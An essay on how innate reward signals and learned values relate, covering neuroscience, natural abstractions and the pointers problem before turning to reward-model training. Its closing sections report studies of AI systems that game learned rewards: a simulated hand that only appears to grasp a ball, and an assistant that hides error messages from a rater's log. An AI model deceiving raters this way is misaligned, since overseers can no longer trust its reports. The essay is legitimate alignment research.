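A child who has the concept of a garden, or of a friend, does not yet care about either. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, tries to explain how caring could arise in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate. The steering part produces reward but has no concept of a friend or a burn. Suppose Ana's friend Ben has burned his hand. Byrnes's account of her compassion runs as follows:

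1. Innate circuits in her brainstem respond to crude patterns such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Any of these turns on a signal that means, roughly, "a person".
2. A learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict that signal. It can then turn the signal on itself, even when Ana is only thinking about Ben.
3. The sight of Ben draws Ana's attention to him, and the predictor learns mainly at such moments. Otherwise it might link the signal to whatever she was daydreaming about.
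4. A different predictor learns which activity in the cortex accompanies displeasure, at times when Ana is attending to her own body. When the "person" signal comes on, her attention to her body lapses for a fraction of a second. Any displeasure that this predictor detects is then Ben's, as it seems to her.
5. If a further innate signal marks Ben as a friend, his apparent displeasure gives Ana negative reward. If it marks him as an enemy, the sign is reversed and she enjoys his pain.

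None of these steps requires the genome to specify where Ana's brain will store the idea of Ben. Byrnes is confident of the first two steps and fairly confident of the next two, but he calls the compassion circuit speculative.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reviews some indirect evidence. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if the innate circuits are elaborate. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so a reward signal can depend on something learned. Neither finding tests the fourth step, on which the account of compassion depends.

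Beren Millidge has proposed that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will apply the same predictions to other people. If this is right, the genome has even less to specify. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta.

On Byrnes's account, Ana's reward depends on what she believes about Ben, so it can be negative while he is abroad and out of sight. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* that evolution might favour this because, if only the sight of a spider gave negative reward, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. An innate reward can therefore resemble Hibbard's model-based reward, which is computed from a history of observations but estimates a fact about the world.

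A false report that Ben had recovered would still satisfy it. Byrnes adds that such a reward gives people a motive to avoid looking at suffering, or to decide that the sufferer doesn't matter. It also gives them some motive to put unhappy people into experience machines against their wishes, though he thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this.

### The signal and the goals it trains

An innate signal trains the brain, but it need not be what the trained brain pursues. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a simplified version of a standard learning rule. Let V(s) be the value that a brain attaches to a situation s, r the reward signal that follows, and s′ the next situation. After each step the brain adds to V(s) the error

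δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose Ana starts with V = 0 for everything, and the sight of green leaves triggers an innate signal of r = 1. The first time she waters the garden and then sees green, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of watering rises to 1. The next time, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the value stays at 1.

The signal r appears only in the update. When Ana chooses, she compares values. She has never tried a screen, so the value she attaches to one depends on what she has learned about gardens and screens, and may well be 0. In that case she would refuse it, even though it would trigger the same signal of 1. If someone installed it anyway, its value would rise to 1, and she might start to want it.

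Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would produce a strong reward signal. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to make the signal match what they value. But Byrnes thinks a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Prolonged exposure to a signal can therefore reshape a person's goals, even if getting the signal was never one of them.

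### Acquired ends and compressed goals

Experiments confirm that animals can acquire new ends. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes a 2005 study by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue alone, so they were no longer using it as a means to the sugar. Rigoli argues that people also adopt ends by imitating others. In a study reported by USC Dornsife, people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and this lasted after the rewards stopped.

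These results show that learning can add to the reward function. The additions may still concern only experience, because what the rats came to value for its own sake was a cue that they perceived.

In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) studied how people handle goals they have only just received. In six experiments, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled "goal", while a wrong answer produced a "nongoal" image. The last column below gives each difference in standard deviations of the individual differences, calculated from the reported t-values.

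| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Points or a single goal image | Better with points; worse still with more goal images (β = 0.073) | 0.51 |
| 2 | 51 | Goals defined by one feature or by three | Better with one | 0.46 |
| 3 | 90 | Points or a new goal image on every trial | 80% and 67% correct | 1.33 |
| 4 | 93 | Points or the same goal image throughout | 80% and 77% correct | 0.37 |
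| 5 | 51 | Goal image repeated on 75% or 25% of trials | 66% and 64% correct, no reliable difference | 0.14 |
| 6 | 51 | Consistent or conflicting goal labels | 62% and 55% correct | 0.47 |

A simple rule helped people in the second experiment, even though every goal image appeared equally often, while repetition alone did not help in the fifth. Molinaro and Collins infer that people compress a goal into a short rule, such as "all goal images are purple", and move it into long-term memory, which frees working memory for the task. In the fourth experiment, people also came to like the goal image, and its lead over the nongoal image grew from 0.05 to 0.65 points on a five-point scale.

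So simplicity may shape what people want, as well as how observers interpret them. Ana might begin by caring whether her garden is alive and gradually come to care instead whether it looks green, because that is easier to check. Molinaro and Collins mention a similar idea from philosophy, value capture, in which people come to pursue simple measures of what they originally cared about. But for someone who already has the concept of a living plant, "alive" is a short rule too. These experiments cannot show which rule people prefer, because every goal was a picture, and achieving it was the same event as seeing it.

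### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx sees a problem with identifying reward with either innate signals or acquired goals. If reward is the signal, love and science are only means of producing it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it directly. If reward is the achievement of acquired goals, something must have guided people in acquiring them, but the goals were supposed to provide that guidance.

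He proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, not value itself. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is of the distance, not the light. Similarly, a reward signal updates an estimate of what he calls basic value, the quantity the mind tries to obtain. An artificial reward signal is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows its source.

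In his formal version, an unknown parameter determines basic value, and the agent updates its beliefs about that parameter by Bayes' rule. This explains how a person could want more than her signals, but it leaves open what she wants. At an ordinary window, Ana can't learn from her signals whether living gardens matter or only the sight of green, and someone watching her can't learn it from her behaviour. She also can't settle the question by calling the screen an illusion, because its signal is misleading only if living gardens are what matters.

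De Font-Reaulx notes that an agent whose signals are systematically misleading can go wrong even with unlimited experience. His example is an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signals respond to sugar. He also does not assume that basic value exists outside the mind. Someone could organise his life around holiness, and we could explain his behaviour by that aim, even if nothing in the world were holy.

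### From the origin of a want to its object

The small size of the genome is a good reason to think that innate reward starts from the senses and the body. It does not follow that people want sensations. Children learn the word "dog" through sounds and pictures, but the word refers to dogs. The genome has to specify the signals and the learning rules, and these can be the same whether Ana grows up to want a living garden or a green view. If they are the same, the length of her genome gives no reason to prefer the outcome-based reading or the experience-based one.

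The argument also has trouble with the particular experience Ana is supposed to want. An innate circuit could respond to green, but a green wall would also trigger it, and Ana does not paint walls green. To fit her behaviour, an experience-based reading has to say that she wants to see her own garden, which requires a learned concept just as wanting the living garden does. If innate rewards cannot use learned concepts, both readings must describe acquired wants.

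The origin of reward matters more for how Ana's wants might change. If she lived behind a screen for years, her innate signals would keep training her, and she might come to want the green view for its own sake. A system guided by those later wants could install the screen first and use her eventual contentment to justify it. Her genome may help to predict that contentment, but it doesn't determine whether the system should serve her current wants or the ones the screen would give her.

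## Do natural abstractions make outcomes cheaper to name?

When both of Ana's rewards can refer to variables in a world model she already has, they take about the same number of bits to specify, unless some variables have shorter names than others. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has proposed a reason some might. A few summaries of the world, which he calls natural abstractions, help almost any mind predict the world, so very different minds should arrive at them. Examples are "tree" and "temperature". If "the garden is alive" is a natural abstraction and "Ana sees green" is not, simplicity would favour the outcome-based reading.

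Wentworth's hypothesis, described in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, that people mostly use these abstractions, and that they come from information that stays relevant far from its source. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can describe its position and orientation with just six numbers, three for each. The jostling of single molecules affects their neighbours, but noise soon wipes out any trace of it further away.

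His "telephone theorem" makes this more precise for worlds in which things directly affect only what is near them. Under the theorem, information can stay relevant over an unlimited distance only if it is passed on almost perfectly intact. Suppose a yes-or-no message travels down a line of people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reversing it. After 100 people it is right 57 per cent of the time, and after 500 it is practically no better than a coin toss.

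The hypothesis would also explain how children learn words so fast. A black-and-white picture of only 100 pixels can take 2^100 forms, so there are 2^(2^100) possible rules for sorting such pictures into apples and everything else. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, so singling out one rule would take 2^100 examples. A child needs only one or two, so she must have a short list of candidate concepts before she hears the word. If the list has 10,000 entries, 14 bits are enough to pick one, and a reward could refer to an entry in the same number of bits.

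### The conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers and never directly observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in another mind's model. They take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, one part holds no further information about the other.
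- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part alone reveals Λ.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of fair dice, which show a six one time in six, and loaded dice, which show a six half the time. Alice takes a die at random and rolls it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls, X₂ the other 500, and Λ the kind of die. Mediation holds exactly, because once Alice knows the kind, the early rolls tell her nothing more about the later ones. Redundancy holds almost exactly. In 500 rolls a fair die shows about 83 sixes and a loaded one about 250, and luck typically shifts either figure by only about ten, so each half of the record gives the die away. (Two single rolls would not do, because one roll reveals very little.)

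Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, but his model has no "kind of die" in it, only the position of a lead weight in millimetres and the colour of the paint. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variables account for everything the two halves have in common, they also determine Alice's. In the exact case, this follows because the two halves are independent once we fix the values of Bob's variables. The kind of die that Alice works out from the first half still always matches the kind she works out from the second, and two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. So fixing Bob's variables fixes the kind of die.

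Natural latents are also the only variables that Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model, whatever model he has. Bob could use the first half of the record, X₁, as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use the second half, X₂. A variable that is certain to be in his model must therefore be readable from either half alone.

Real cases are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her first note, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines her note to within about 0.12 bits. The temperature of a gas is similar, since any fair-sized chunk gives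 the same reading and distant chunks have little else in common.

### From a shared variable to a short name

Hibbard's agents learn their own world models, so nobody can say in advance which variable will represent the garden. But an instruction can identify a natural latent without naming its variable. For example, it could specify whatever can be inferred from either a plant's leaves or its roots and also explains what they have in common. That is roughly whether the plant is alive, and the instruction works in any model that predicts leaves and roots. Suppose these two conditions take 150 bits to write down. Someone who wants twenty different things needs to write the conditions only once, and then needs only a few bits for each thing to specify its parts.

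However, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variables determine Alice's, and doesn't limit the length of the program that converts one into the other. Wentworth mentions in the AXRP interview that a mind could perform perfectly while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs. If the key took 1,000 bits, referring to that mind's concept of a living plant would take about 1,000 bits too. He expects selection to favour minds that work robustly, and robust minds to use natural abstractions without encrypting them. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from artificial neural networks.

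### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Huh's group gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the matching captions to language networks. They counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces. The overlap was larger for better language networks.

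Text models give some of the most striking support. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate points from one model's space into another's without showing it the same text in both. They tested all 20 pairings of five models on the kind of text used in training. The candidate nearest the translated point, out of 8,192, was the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pairing. On hospital records, the figure fell to 1 per cent for one pairing but stayed at 100 per cent for another. A translation that works for everyday gardens might fail in the same way for gardens behind screens.

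Later work has narrowed the claim about images and language. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large networks can look alike by accident. Wider networks have more dimensions in which to match by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but find little evidence that the spaces as a whole converge.

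*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong distinction between what networks share and what they don't. The researchers linked all 1,024 items in each space by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that the trees had in common. This test covers the whole space but ignores the lengths of the links. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would produce. When the lengths also had to match, scores fell sharply for both the trees and nearest neighbours. At a setting where a 1 per cent difference in length cuts a link's credit to 37 per cent, less than 6 per cent of the original score remained. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores somewhat, but the tendency of larger networks to agree more also faded. On this evidence, networks share relations between things at every scale, but not distances.

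The size of the collection matters even more. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The image network could then find a car in the same pose, while the language network found a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of image networks, or of language networks, still had an overlap of 35 to 62 per cent in the enlarged collections. Richer captions helped, but the gains levelled off by about 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, agreement between images and text stayed steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

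Broad categories may be enough for naming a garden, but Ana's two rewards differ only over a dead garden that looks alive, which is a very fine distinction. The image networks in these studies received only pictures as input, so they could not distinguish a garden from a perfect picture of one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that finding similar structures inside different models is not enough to establish what those structures represent. Philosophers call a version of this problem the disjunction problem. If something in a network responds both to gardens and to pictures of gardens, it might stand for gardens or for anything that looks like one. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

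A network may also share a variable with others and make little use of it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before the models' inner states began to show whether they would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Untrained networks scored 0.864 against 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the measured similarity comes from how engineers build networks. Usama and Chang also found a little information about whether an answer would be correct that carried over between models. It predicted correctness 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common result. Removing this information changed at most 5.5 per cent of the answers. Similarly, Ana could have a good concept of a living garden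 without wanting one.

### Experiences can be natural latents too

Suppose minds do converge on "the garden is alive" and have a short name for it. This favours the outcome-based reading only if experiences need longer names, and the two conditions for a natural latent give little reason to think they do. Let the two parts be the left and right halves of Ana's view. We can tell from either half whether the view is green, and once we know that, knowing the details on the left barely helps us predict those on the right. So "Ana sees green" is roughly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell themselves illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which we can tell from any small patch of a picture of it.

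They also prove that two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other. While Ana has only an ordinary window, she sees green exactly when the garden is alive, so the two are mathematically the same variable. With a screen, they can differ. The leaves and roots then reveal whether the garden is alive, while the halves of her view reveal whether it looks green. Each variable is natural relative to its own parts. The theory assumes that the two minds have already agreed on which parts to start from, and does not determine that choice.

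Pleasure and pain may pass the test as well. If Ana burns her hand, her cry, her flinch and her account of it afterwards all reveal that she is in pain, and the pain explains much of what they have in common. "Looks good to Ana" has similar traces in her words, her face and how long she lingers at the window. A system that learns from her ratings might find this variable before it finds the garden, because her opinion explains every rating, including the mistaken ones. (What trained reward models actually pick up is a separate question.)

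Experiences, like outcomes, can leave information at a distance. A living garden affects bees, neighbours and next year's soil. A glimpse of green on one morning may affect nothing outside Ana's head, but an experience that never influenced her actions could not explain why she waters the garden. Any experience that is a serious candidate for her reward therefore leaves traces in her behaviour, which an observer can see.

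As Wentworth points out, people care about windows and trees and hardly ever about quantum fields, so a learner that knew the natural abstractions could ignore almost every conceivable reward. Suppose this shortens the description of what Ana wants from 1,000 bits to 14. Both readings become 986 bits shorter, so the odds between them stay the same.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's reason for thinking that people value outcomes does not depend on simplicity. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people mostly care about latent variables in their own world models, such as trees or the happiness of strangers, and that they want the world itself to be a certain way rather than merely to believe it is. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that the news ignores. She sees nothing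 wrong in the pictures and ranks it level with the others. When pictures of another world include a news report about mass graves, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

The difficulty arises even for an ideal reasoner. Like Hibbard's agents, she acts on the average reward her own model predicts, so she never has to find out the true value of the latent variable or how well she did.

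Wentworth gives the example of a customer who pays to have names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a worker removes the plaque at the last minute, the customer may never know. On the outcome-based reading, the worker has cheated her of what she wanted. On the experience-based reading, she wanted the pleasure of thinking about the plaque, and she still has it. Many people would say she was cheated, which supports the outcome-based reading if we take them at their word. But a hedonist can attribute their answer to the distress of imagining the spacecraft without the plaque, much as he explains why people refuse the experience machine, so the example doesn't prove the outcome-based reading.

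That reading also has its own problem, because a variable in someone's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) develops the case by imagining someone who is honest, works hard and refrains from murdering her relatives because she thinks this keeps her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learns there are no ghosts, she might keep all these values and drop the explanation. She might instead abandon everything the ghosts had justified and keep only things like beauty and dancing, or she might sort through her values one by one. An observer could perhaps predict her reaction, but she might not trust it herself and might want help thinking it through.

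A preference for simplicity can lead a model to include such variables. Demski compares two models of five things that tend to occur together. Linking every pair directly takes ten links, but linking all five to one hidden cause takes only five. Many psychologists think that depression is a group of problems that reinforce one another, without a single underlying cause. People may still find it easier to think of depression as one thing and want it gone. A system that modeled only the separate problems would have no variable for depression. It could still find people's belief that they were depressed, and Demski warns against letting it adopt the goal of changing that belief. The same risk arises when someone values the happiness of ghosts. "She believes the ghosts are happy" can be true in a world without ghosts, so a system that looks only for things that exist will tend to target her belief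 instead of what she values.

### Using the person's own beliefs

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth that a helper should take on a person's beliefs along with her reward. If an AI has Ana's reward exactly right but thinks the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans could be terrible judged by her beliefs. If she has good reason to trust the AI's model more than her own, an AI that reasoned from her beliefs would trust that model too, so it would lose nothing by starting from them. When Demski made similar suggestions earlier, others objected that human beliefs are far too irrational for this. He answers that he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Wentworth agrees that such reflection matters, but still hopes for a general method of matching variables between models, which would report a failure in cases like ghosts.

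Demski also says that for an AI to follow a variable it models differently from a person, its estimates should track the truth as the person understands it. Tracking only her own estimates isn't enough, because an AI could do that by fooling her. A patient may believe that an outstanding psychiatrist can judge the depth of her depression better than she can. Likewise, Ana may believe that a soil probe is a better guide to her garden than her eyes. An AI that followed her beliefs would then use the probe, and it would reject the screen because she knows that a screen shows green whatever happens to the plants.

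All this assumes that she wants the garden to be alive. If she wants to see green instead, then by her own beliefs she should choose the screen. Demski's proposal would safely carry the variable she values from her model into the AI's, but something else must first determine which variable that is.

### States that no experiment can tell apart

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, limits the outcomes that a reward can depend on. The paper begins with an agent that has two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The agent does not know which is which and cannot find out, because it always observes the same thing. Suppose it starts in a state with reward 1/2, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that knew the right action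 could get a total of 9.5, but one that thinks the two possibilities equally likely can expect only 5, whatever it does.

Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing in the world. Giving money to prevent malaria on another continent is different, because someone could check on the people saved even if the donor never sees them.

Kosoy's remedy defines a state by the probability of everything the agent might observe from then on, under every course of action open to it. Two states with the same probabilities count as one, so the reward must treat them alike. She proves that for any reward of this kind, subject to some mathematical conditions, there is an experiment whose result gives the right reward on average. The agent does not have to run the experiment. In her example, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can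 open a shutter to look, but this sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips. The best plan is to keep the shutter closed most of the time, even though the agent then cannot see the paperclips.

Under the definition, whether a living garden and a dead one are different states depends on what Ana could find out. They are different if she could walk round the screen and touch the plants, and she can then want the living one even if she never goes to look. If nothing she could do would ever reveal the difference, they are the same state, and no reward can be higher for one than for the other. The definition therefore allows both an outcome-based and an experience-based reward at any ordinary screen, so it can't be used to choose between them.

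It also excludes some things that people seem to want. Once the spacecraft is beyond the customer's reach, she cannot learn whether the plaque is on board, so its presence can no longer matter. Similarly, Kosoy acknowledges that her definition does not seem to cover a bodyguard robot that would sacrifice itself to save someone, because the outcome it wants comes after its observations have ended. The definition also would not easily cover Ana if she wanted the garden to outlive her.

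### Wants without a natural name

People don't value a variable just because it is easy to name. The temperature of a gas is a standard example of a natural latent, but few people want a gas to be as hot as possible for its own sake. People also want things that fail the conditions for a natural latent. Suppose Ana has a rose that her grandmother planted, and a nursery sells a genetically identical one of the same size. Ana could not tell from any leaf or root which of the two is growing in her garden. Her photographs and memories record where the first rose came from, but they would be the same if someone had swapped the plants last night. So "this is my grandmother's rose" fails the redundancy condition, though "this looks like my grandmother's rose" easily satisfies it.

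If Ana would object to the swap, a preference for natural variables favours the wrong reward. The plaque is a similar case, because no trace of it reaches Earth once the spacecraft is far enough away. People show most clearly that they care about a fact for its own sake when it will never affect anything they experience. Such a fact is also the least likely to have a natural name, so a prior that favours natural names would count against the outcome-based reading in the cases that best support it.

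## Which reading do trained reward models pick up?

Companies train reward models; no deployed system ranks Ana's possible rewards by description length, which no general procedure can compute. A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI's outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers adjust the network until the chosen outputs tend to score higher. They then train the AI to earn high scores. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped produce ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

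Comparisons, like Ana's watering, don't settle what the reward is. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that in general no single reward function fits the comparisons best. Which of the fitting functions a network computes depends on its architecture, training and inputs.

### What a network favours when several functions fit

To see which functions a network favors before training, researchers set its weights at random, note which yes-or-no function it computes, and repeat this many times. Simple functions turn up far more often than complicated ones. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a function's frequency roughly halves with each extra bit of its length after Lempel–Ziv compression, the kind used in zip files. This looks like a simplicity prior, but *Solomonoff induction* expresses doubt that the comparison is useful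 or even meaningful. Lempel–Ziv compression mainly finds repeated patterns, so it can hardly shorten a million digits of π, although a short program can print them.

A second approach is to examine the size of the trained weights. Engineers often penalize large weights, a practice called weight decay. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that this penalty is closely related to description length for one family of networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function takes K bits, the smallest total weight of a network that computes it is about K / log₂ K, measured in units of the smallest allowed weight. A function whose shortest program is 1,000,000 bits long needs about 50,000 units.

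The formula is exact only in the limit of very long programs. At this size, a 1 per cent error would be 500 units, whereas a 34-bit difference between Ana's two rewards would change the total by less than two units. The result also concerns the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find. Musat adds that the usual random distributions over weights seem unlikely to match the prior over programs.

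The most direct test offers a network several clues and observes which one it uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model p has a fixed cost of L(p) bits, plus D(p) bits for each of N examples, because its predictions are imperfect. The learner should pick the model with the smallest

L(p) + N · D(p).

They estimate L(p) with prequential coding. A network predicts each example after training only on the earlier ones, and the estimate is the number of extra bits needed to encode the examples before the network has learned the pattern.

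Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was reliable but harder to learn. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when examples are few, and on shape once there are enough for its better predictions to outweigh its extra complexity. A third clue, a watermark, could improve predictions further but required memorising arbitrary patterns, so a network should use it only with even more data. The networks switched clues in the predicted order. More data therefore helped at first but could later do harm, because a network that relied on watermarks could fail on new images with different ones.

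The same formula applies to Ana's case. Suppose a network needs 500 more bits to represent "the garden is alive" than "the view is green". One example in a hundred shows a dead garden behind a screen, labelled by someone who has checked the plants, and the green-view model takes 5 extra bits to encode each of these labels. The average excess is 0.05 bits per example, so the network should switch to "alive" after 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 examples. If every example comes from an ordinary window, the excess is zero and no amount of data will produce the switch.

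The fixed part of a model's complexity also depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm can already contain knowledge that makes some models simple to specify. Greenness might be simple to represent in a network trained earlier on photographs, and life might be simple to represent in one trained on botanical records. In effect, engineers choose a new programming language each time they change the network or its earlier training.

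Engineers can also build in a preference for simplicity by hand. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the infinitely many rewards that fit one policy, then look for the one that changes least often over time or uses the fewest features. A fast algorithm can exactly minimise the number of changes, but not description length. But both of Ana's rewards stay constant over time and use a single feature, so neither criterion favours one over the other.

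### Means learned as ends

People's choices depend on what they expect to happen later. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

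The standard method of reward learning can confuse these cases. Suppose Alice compares two short clips that start in the same situation and end in situations s and s′. If she takes into account everything she expects to follow, she picks the first with probability

σ(V(s) − V(s′)).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference into a probability, and V(s), the value of s, is how much more reward than average she expects from that point on. The standard method assumes she counts only the reward within the clips, so it models the same probability as σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)), where r̂ is the learned reward. The two formulas agree only if r̂ and V differ by a constant. Given enough comparisons of this kind, the method learns the value of each situation instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

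Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go in an example with three states, whose rewards are 0, −1 and a large number M. Suppose M is 20 and Ana has a rose that flowers for one day at a time. Between flowerings she waits 15 days on average, with a reward of 0 each day. The rose then spends a day in bud, when she protects it from frost, for a reward of −1. The next day it flowers, for a reward of 20. A full cycle averages 17 days and has a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 a day. An assistant can also chill the bud to stop it from opening, which gives Ana a reward of −1 a day for as long as it continues.

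The extended version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives general formulas for the values. With these numbers and the value of waiting set to 0, the formulas give the following.

| | True reward | Value learned as reward | 85% reward, 15% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In bud | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| In flower | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Daily average if the rose flowers | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
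| Daily average if the bud stays chilled | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |

The bud has a high value because a flower is about to follow. An assistant that treats this value as a reward will keep the rose in bud for ever, which is the worst possible outcome for Ana. Any mixture with more than about 13 per cent value leads to the same plan. If the flower were worth 1,000 and came after a wait of 1,000 days, 0.2 per cent would be enough.

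Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model gave a high score for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

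The chilled rose is a failure whether Ana wants it to flower or wants to see it flower, and at an ordinary window the method learns the same function from either reward. But the two readings differ in what counts as a means. If Ana ultimately wants a pleasant view, the method will attach reward to the living garden because it is a means to that view. If she ultimately wants the garden to live, looking out of the window may be a means, since that is how she notices wilting plants, and the method will then attach reward to looking. A reward model that gives living gardens a high score is therefore weak evidence that people want them for their own sake.

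### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who compare outputs often can't see everything the AI did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like it was grasping the ball, so the raters approved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what the standard method learns from such raters. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. If she thinks a log without error messages seldom means a hidden failure, she rates it well, and the assistant learns to hide errors. In another, the assistant learns to fill the log with details she would rather not read, because otherwise she would doubt that it had done the work. Lang and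 colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best to her.

Suppose a rater cares only about whether Ana's garden is alive and judges it from photographs. When she sees green, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the garden is alive and a 10 per cent chance that it is dead behind a screen. Her judgement is then the average of the two rewards, weighted by these chances. The three rewards below all give brown views 0, and all give her the same average when she sees green. (Living gardens behind screens are left out.)

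| Reward | Living garden | Dead garden behind a screen | Her average on seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a living garden | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| For a green view, rescaled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| For a hidden dead garden | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

All three predict the same comparisons, however many she makes. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the rater's choices determine the reward only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under all her beliefs, even if the learner knows those beliefs exactly. Requiring the reward to add up over many steps sometimes removes this ambiguity, as in the example of the overlong log.

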